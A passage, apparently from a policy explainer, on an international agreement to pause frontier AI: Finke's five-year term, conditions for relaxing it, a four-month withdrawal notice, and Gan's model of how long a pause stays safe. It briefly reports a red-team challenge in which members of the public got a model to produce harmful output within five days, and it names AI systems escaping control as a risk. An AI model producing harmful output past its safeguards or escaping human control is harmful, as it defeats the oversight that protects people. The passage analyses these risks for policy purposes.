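| No AI incidents have occurred | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Extraordinary events lead a member to withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |

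The condition that best tracks the danger is also hard to define. In one safety test Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and nobody succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A condition based on the first test would have relaxed the limit too soon. If the condition depended on incidents instead, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one deliberately.

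Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A member could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to compete. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long. At METR's rate, the length of task AI can complete would slightly more than double in that time.

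A right to leave makes the agreement less binding, but it lets a dissatisfied country leave openly instead of cheating, which warns the others. They may dispute whether its reasons for leaving are good enough. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise the withdrawal.

Five years is also a long time in Gan's model, where a single pause of less than 12 months would end before the follower could catch up, even if nobody noticed it was cheating. After a year of honest compliance, a second pause would have to be shorter than 8.6 months to offer the same protection, and hidden progress during the first pause would lower that limit further. Governments would have to choose between renewing short agreements often, with a chance of collapse each time, and paying for enough monitoring to make a long one safe.
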